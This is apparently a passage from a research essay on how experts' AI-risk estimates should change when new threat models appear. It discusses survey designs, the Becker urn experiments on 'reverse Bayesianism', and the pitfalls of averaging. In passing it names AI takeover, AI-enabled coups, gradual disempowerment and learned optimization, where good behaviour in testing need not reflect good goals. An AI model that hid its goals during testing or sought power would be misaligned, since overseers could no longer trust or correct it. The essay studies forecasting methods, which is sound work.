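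One way to account for changes that would have happened anyway is to survey two groups twice, with only one learning of the new threat model in between. The estimated effect is the change in that group's risk estimate minus the change in the other's. If readers of a paper go from 12% to 17% while non-readers go from 8% to 10%, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. The groups can start at different levels, but the method only works if their estimates would have changed by the same amount without the paper.

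That assumption is doubtful here. People who read papers about AI risk also tend to follow AI news, so a new AI model or a resignation may change their estimates more than other people's. Several surveys before the publication would help by showing whether the two groups' estimates had been moving together.

As a rough substitute for a record of what respondents had read, ESPAI asked how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts reports that 10.3% chose the highest answer, that the subject was a particular interest. That would be about 136 of the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question in 2023. With a group of that size in each of two waves, chance alone could move its mean by more than 5 points in either direction. The group's membership would also change as respondents who became fascinated by a new threat model joined it.

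A better survey would ask respondents which papers they had read from a list that included one invented title, to identify people who overstate their reading. A few questions about the argument would identify those who had learned of it second-hand.

### Showing a new scenario to a random half

Researchers can rule out most other causes of a change in estimates by describing the new threat model to a random half of a survey's respondents. Both halves have seen the same news and policies, so any difference in their estimates comes from the description or from chance.

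The 2023 ESPAI data allow a partial test. AI Impacts asked a random half of respondents to rate the eleven scenarios, including the one about economic powerlessness, before the survey mentioned extinction. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could compare the two halves' later extinction estimates. Across all three versions of the extinction question, the comparison should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.6 points. However, it would measure the effect of the whole list, and most of the scenarios were already familiar.

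The weakness of this design is that a description can raise an estimate merely by reminding people of a danger, as the ESPAI question about losing control may have done. To test for this, a third group could read an equally long description of an old threat model, such as Bostrom's takeover scenario. If the new scenario raised estimates no more than the old one, a reminder would be enough to explain the rise. Respondents would also have to say beforehand which threat models they knew, without being shown the new one. They could do this by listing, in their own words, the routes to catastrophe they had considered.

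Reading a paragraph in a survey is also very different from how specialists learn about a new idea. They read the paper, argue about it with colleagues and hear objections, and their estimates may take months to settle.

### Questioning a panel around a publication

A standing panel could answer the same question shortly before and after a paper appears. Comparing each person's two answers would remove the lasting differences between people. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both surveys on AI's impact. A panel of that size would give a standard error of 0.9 points for the average change, if estimates varied as much as they do in ESPAI and the correlation between a person's two answers were 0.8. Two separate samples would need about 1,300 people each to reach the same standard error.

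A short gap between surveys reduces the influence of other news but can't exclude it. LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included questions on the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record was 1.5 hours when the wave began. Three days before it ended, the testing group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Only panelists who answered after that could have known that the record had doubled.

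If Dietterich's objection in Scientific American is right, answering questions about extinction every few months will also gradually make a panel unrepresentative of other experts. And few panelists will read any given paper in the month it appears.

Random assignment would help separate a paper's effect from the effects of other news and of members choosing whether to read it. If the panel's organisers had early access to a forthcoming paper, they could send it to a random half of the members and give it to the others only after the second survey. Some members who received it would not read it, and some of the others would find it anyway, but the organisers could correct for this. Suppose 70% of those who received the paper read it, 20% of the others did, and the average estimate rose by one point more in the half that received it. Sending the paper led an extra 50% of that half to read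 it, so the estimated effect on those additional readers is 1 / 0.5, or 2 points. This assumes that receiving the paper affects people's estimates only if they read it.

The small number of people is again the difficulty. With 132 members in each half and the same assumptions about their answers, a single trial could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more between the halves. Repeating the trial with five papers would lower that threshold to about 2.2 points, but the result would be the average effect of five different threat models.

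## Do the records fit proportional rescaling?

Under reverse Bayesianism, people who learn of a new AI threat model should shrink all their old probabilities by the same factor. Nobody has collected the data that would show whether they do. In laboratory tests with urns, people roughly followed the rule on average, but they did not keep the ratios between their old probabilities when the whole urn might have changed. The few published AI estimates that allow a check fit the rule poorly, but they are group figures, which can depart from the rule even when every person in the group follows it.

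### A surprise added to an urn

Becker and colleagues ran their first experiment with 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. The students watched an assistant draw 20 balls from an urn, putting each one back. Of the 60 balls in the urn, 24 carried a prize of 80 tokens and 36 a prize of 190, but the students had to estimate these proportions from the draws. The researchers then brought out a hidden second urn, showed one ball from it and emptied it into the first. The second urn held 15 balls, all worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. The students estimated the probabilities again, now for three prizes.

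The payment rule rewarded honest estimates. Suppose a student put the chance of drawing a prize from the urn at 40%. The computer picked a random percentage. If it was 40 or lower, she received a bet that paid with the true chance of drawing a prize. If it was higher, she received a bet that paid with the random percentage. Stating a number above or below her real estimate could leave her with the worse of the two bets, but could never get her a better one.

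Adding the new balls lowered the true probability of the 80-token prize from 40% to 32%, and that of the 190-token prize from 60% to 48%. The students' average estimates fell by similar amounts, 8 to 10 percentage points for the first prize and 11 to 14 for the second. The ratio between the two true probabilities stayed at 0.67. In a 2023 talk, Becker and colleagues reported that the ratio between the students' estimates changed by less than 0.04 on average in each of the experiment's four groups.

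Individual answers varied more, and only 68 of 343 students kept exactly the same ratio. That is unsurprising, since the arithmetic can be hard, as Becker and colleagues point out. Someone who starts at 70% and 30% and gives a new prize 15% has to lower the first two to 59.5% and 25.5%. Most students who changed the ratio changed it only slightly. In one group, 61 of 100 students moved it in one direction and 29 in the other, which is too uneven to be chance, but the average change was close to zero.

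Ideally, the surprise would come without warning and affect the students' payments immediately. Becker and colleagues worried that this would amount to deceiving them, so they gave each group only one of the two features. They told some students that the urn held "two and only two prizes" and paid their first bets from the original urn. They warned the others that new balls might be added, and paid their bets from the changed urn. The average ratio hardly changed in either group.

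### What happened to the residual

The students' estimates did not have to add up to 100%, so anything left over was a residual for prizes they had not seen. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 students left no residual. Even among the 193 who had heard that new balls might be added, only six left anything for them. After the surprise, the number of students with a positive residual rose from 10 to 44, though 81% of all students kept the same residual as before. (That last figure comes from the 2023 talk. A table in the 2021 working paper has most students changing their residual, but it contradicts the paper's other counts.)

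Someone who leaves a residual of zero may still have surprises in mind. The warned students wanted about 25% more tokens than the others to give up a draw from the original urn, so some of them may have hoped for better prizes while assigning them no probability. Becker and colleagues add that people generally tend to ask more for uncertain prospects. An AI survey respondent whose probabilities for the listed scenarios add up to 100% could likewise vaguely expect other dangers.

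In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns without knowing which colours the urns held. After every draw, they estimated the number of marbles of each colour seen so far and the total number of marbles of all unseen colours. After correction for the number of tests, the ratios between their estimates for the earlier colours did not change significantly when a third or fourth colour appeared.

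When the third colour appeared in the last urn, 78 of 173 students kept the ratio between the first two, and 44 of those had not changed either estimate. Those 44 may have been lazy, since a button that re-entered their previous answers made it easy to leave old estimates alone. Or they may have taken the new colour's probability entirely from the residual, as Ben did with scenario C.

The residual fell by about 0.7 percentage points with each draw, and by another 8.4 points when the draw showed a new colour. About a third of the students still expected an unseen colour after the last draw. Students whose first urn had four colours did not expect more surprises from later urns than students whose first urn had two. If readers of AI safety research behave the same way, a decade of new threat models may not lead them to assign more probability to threat models that have not yet been named.

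The new colour and the remaining residual together came to between 1.2 and 2.3 times the old residual. Becker and colleagues treat this as an error, because dividing a possibility into parts should not make it more probable. Some of the increase may be reasonable, though, since drawing a green marble is evidence that green marbles are common. The naturalist with θ = 1 and α = 0, who has caught ten animals, gives new species a probability of 9%. If her eleventh catch is a new species, she should give that species 8.3% and further new ones another 8.3%, which together are 1.8 times her old residual.

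Someone who reads about a threat model has not seen a catastrophe happen, so this justification mostly doesn't apply. The increase might occur anyway. If Ben assigned a combined 12% to the new scenario and his remaining residual, twice his old 6%, and rescaled everything else, his total risk would rise from 10% to nearly 16%.

### When the old urn may be gone

People who ignore new information also keep their old ratios, so the results of the first two experiments could have reflected inattention rather than reverse Bayesianism. The team therefore designed a third experiment, in which attentive people should change their ratios. Becker (2023) describes the plan in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, and the team carried it out with 241 participants. Participants drew 40 marbles from each of three virtual urns, knowing that the contents might change after the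 30th draw in the first urn, the 20th in the second and the 10th in the third. About half also knew that if the contents changed, the new marbles would be in five colours, in equal numbers.

Suppose one of the better-informed participants had judged black marbles three times as common as white ones. Once convinced that the contents had changed and that black and white were still among the five colours, she should put each at 20%, which would lower the ratio of black to white from 3:1 to 1:1.

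*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the project, reports that people do respond to this kind of possibility. When a regime change could happen, they "eventually overhaul their model of the old world". The delay matters for AI risk because neither the Harvard study nor Field's survey could have recorded a rethink that took several weeks.

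### An extra item or a reason to rethink the list

In the first experiment, the students could see that the old balls were still in the urn. A paper about a new threat model describes a threat but doesn't add one to the world, and its readers have to decide without similar evidence whether their other beliefs still hold.

AI-enabled coups are close to an extra item for a reader who had worried only about rogue AI. Learned optimization is closer to a regime change for anyone who had treated good behaviour in testing as proof of good goals, because it weakens the evidence behind many of their other estimates. Bossaerts and Vizard (2026), in *Belief Repair After Neglected Events*, registered a Cambridge experiment that may help explain such cases. Participants report their beliefs and later receive information that clarifies what they saw.

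Gradual disempowerment fits neither description well, because it happens in futures where no AI system seizes power. Suppose someone assigns a 90% probability to a safe outcome and 10% to an AI takeover. After reading the paper, she decides that humans would slowly lose their influence in a tenth of the futures she had called safe.

| | Before | Taken only from "safe" | Proportional rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
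| Safe | 90% | 81% | 81.9% |
| AI takeover | 10% | 10% | 9.1% |
| Gradual disempowerment | not considered | 9% | 9% |
| **Total risk** | **10%** | **19%** | **18.1%** |

Her reasoning breaks the rule, but no answer differs from the rescaled one by more than 0.9 points. If she rounded to whole percentages, the difference would be a single point. When the old risks are small, shrinking them a little gives almost the same numbers as leaving them unchanged, so it will be hard to tell from surveys which way people reasoned.

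### ESPAI's five outcomes

If only the probability of the worst of the five long-run outcomes changed between two ESPAI waves, the other four probabilities should keep the same ratios to one another. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the means for that year, and Grace and colleagues put the 2023 mean for "extremely bad" at 9%. The last column shows what the other four means would be in 2023 if they all grew by the same factor, 0.91 / 0.86.

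| Outcome | Mean, 2022 | 2023, if the other four kept their ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 25.4% |
| On balance good | 26% | 27.5% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 9% |

Under proportional rescaling, the probability of "extremely good" should have risen by more than a percentage point. Grace and colleagues instead report that the average probability of extreme outcomes, "good *or* bad", fell slightly, which suggests that the probability of "extremely good" fell too. If it was no higher than 24% in 2023, the three middle outcomes must have risen from a total of 61% to at least 67%. The ratio of "extremely good" to those three would then have dropped from 0.39 to 0.36 or less.

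The ratios probably did not hold, but the evidence is weak. If answers about "extremely good" were as spread out as those about extinction, the standard error of the change would be about 1 point, and chance could easily explain a shortfall of 1.4 points. The probability of the worst outcome also fell, whereas adding a new catastrophe scenario by proportional rescaling would have raised it. Awareness growth of this kind was not the main reason the averages moved that year.

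Rescaling fits even less well with the fall in the median for "extremely good" from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. To make that change by rescaling alone, one person would have to assign half of her total probability to new catastrophe scenarios, which would raise her "extremely bad" from 5% to 52.5%. The group's median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%. Researchers may have become less hopeful about the benefits of AI, or different people may have answered, but new threat models and proportional rescaling can't explain the fall.

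The medians did not change between 2022 and 2023, which fits proportional rescaling, but rounding would produce the same result. The share of people who answer 0% might be more informative. Grace (2022) reports that 25% of respondents that year gave "extremely bad" a 0% chance. Ordinary updating can't raise a probability from zero, so awareness growth should show up as people switching from 0% to a positive number. If a tenth of these people had moved to 5%, the share at zero would have fallen from 25% to 22.5%, while the mean would have risen by only about 0.1 points. However, some people who answered 0% presumably meant "less than half a percent" and could have moved for other reasons.

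### How much rescaling could explain the 69%

In the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, 69% said they had lowered their probability for Bostrom's takeover scenario since joining the field. Rescaling lowers the probability of every old scenario, so it seems to explain their answers without assuming that they doubted Bostrom's argument. Whether this explanation works depends on what they meant by "probability".

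Suppose they meant the chance that the scenario happens. The median respondent put the total risk at about 10%, so the new scenarios could account for at most 10%, and rescaling could have lowered the probability of Bostrom's scenario by at most a tenth of its earlier value. If his scenario now made up an eighth of the risk and all the others were new, its probability would have fallen only from 1.37% to 1.25%. Few people would remember so small a change. The respondent's estimate of total risk would also have started at 1.37% and risen sevenfold. That is hard to believe of people who entered the field because of Bostrom's book.

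On this reading, most of the 69% must have changed their minds about the scenario itself, or decided that another disaster would probably happen first. But respondents may have been thinking of the scenario's share of the total risk, since the survey's main questions asked for shares. The same person's share would have fallen from 100% to 12.5% without any new doubt about the scenario. To tell these explanations apart, the organisers would have needed each person's probabilities for Bostrom's scenario and for a safe outcome, both when they joined and at the time of the survey.

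### Why group averages cannot settle it

The averaging problem described earlier would remain even with perfect samples and unrounded answers, and the distortion can be large. Suppose a survey has two respondents and three outcomes, and only person A learns of a new worst-case scenario. A assigns it a probability of 50% and halves all their other probabilities.

| | Good | Bad | Worst | New scenario | Ratio of good to bad |
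|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 80% | 10% | 10% | not considered | 8 |
| A after | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 8 |
| B, both times | 40% | 40% | 20% | none | 1 |
| **Average before** | **60%** | **25%** | **15%** | **none** | **2.4** |
| **Average after** | **40%** | **22.5%** | **12.5%** | **25%** | **1.8** |

A followed the rule exactly and B changed no estimates, yet the group's ratio fell by a quarter. An analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that the new scenario had made the good outcome less likely relative to the bad one.

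To see why, write gᵢ and bᵢ for a person's original probabilities of the good and bad outcomes, and nᵢ for the probability they give the new scenario. If everyone follows the rule, the group's new ratio is:

Σ (1 − nᵢ) gᵢ / Σ (1 − nᵢ) bᵢ

Each person's old opinion now counts in proportion to 1 − nᵢ, so the people who give the new scenario the highest probability have the least influence on the ratio. Here A's opinion counts half as much as B's, which moves the group's ratio towards B's ratio of 1. The ratio is certain to stay the same only if everyone gives the new scenario the same probability or everyone started with the same ratio. Neither is likely for AI risk, because researchers start with very different estimates and react differently to the same paper.

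A group can also appear to fit the rule when its members break it. If A moves 10 points from good to bad and B moves 10 points from bad to good, A's ratio falls from 8 to 3.5 and B's rises from 1 to 1.7. Both break the rule, but the group's ratio stays at 2.4.

Geometric means would remove the first problem. With two people, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their answers. It falls from 56.6% to 40% for the good outcome and from 20% to 14.1% for the bad one. The ratio stays at 2.8 because A's halving lowers both means by the same proportion. Researchers with the individual ESPAI answers could calculate these means for two waves, but they would have to decide what an answer of 0% stands for, because a single one makes the geometric mean zero. Changes in opposite directions could still cancel out.

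### The smallest dataset that would test the rule

The individual-level test described earlier needs at least five probabilities from each person. They estimate two old outcomes before learning of the new scenario, then estimate the same two again afterwards, along with the new scenario. Asking for the residual both times brings the total to seven.

The test also needs a comparison group, because people rarely give the same number twice. The group size needed depends on what people do instead of rescaling. Suppose they start with 6% for A and 4% for B, give the new scenario 2%, and take all of it from A. The ratio of A to B then falls from 1.5 to 1. If people's ratios typically vary by a factor of two between surveys anyway, a test with about 50 people in each group would detect the fall four times out of five. If only a quarter of people reasoned this way and the rest rescaled, each group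 would need about 750.

Half of such a dataset may already exist. The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers collected estimates of the total risk and of each scenario's share of it. Multiplying a respondent's share for each scenario by their total gives their probability for that scenario, and subtracting the total from 100% gives their probability of avoiding catastrophe. If the organisers can still match answers to people, they could ask the same people the same questions again, with gradual disempowerment added. Six years of other news would make any change in the ratios hard to explain, but unchanged ratios would be good evidence for the rule.
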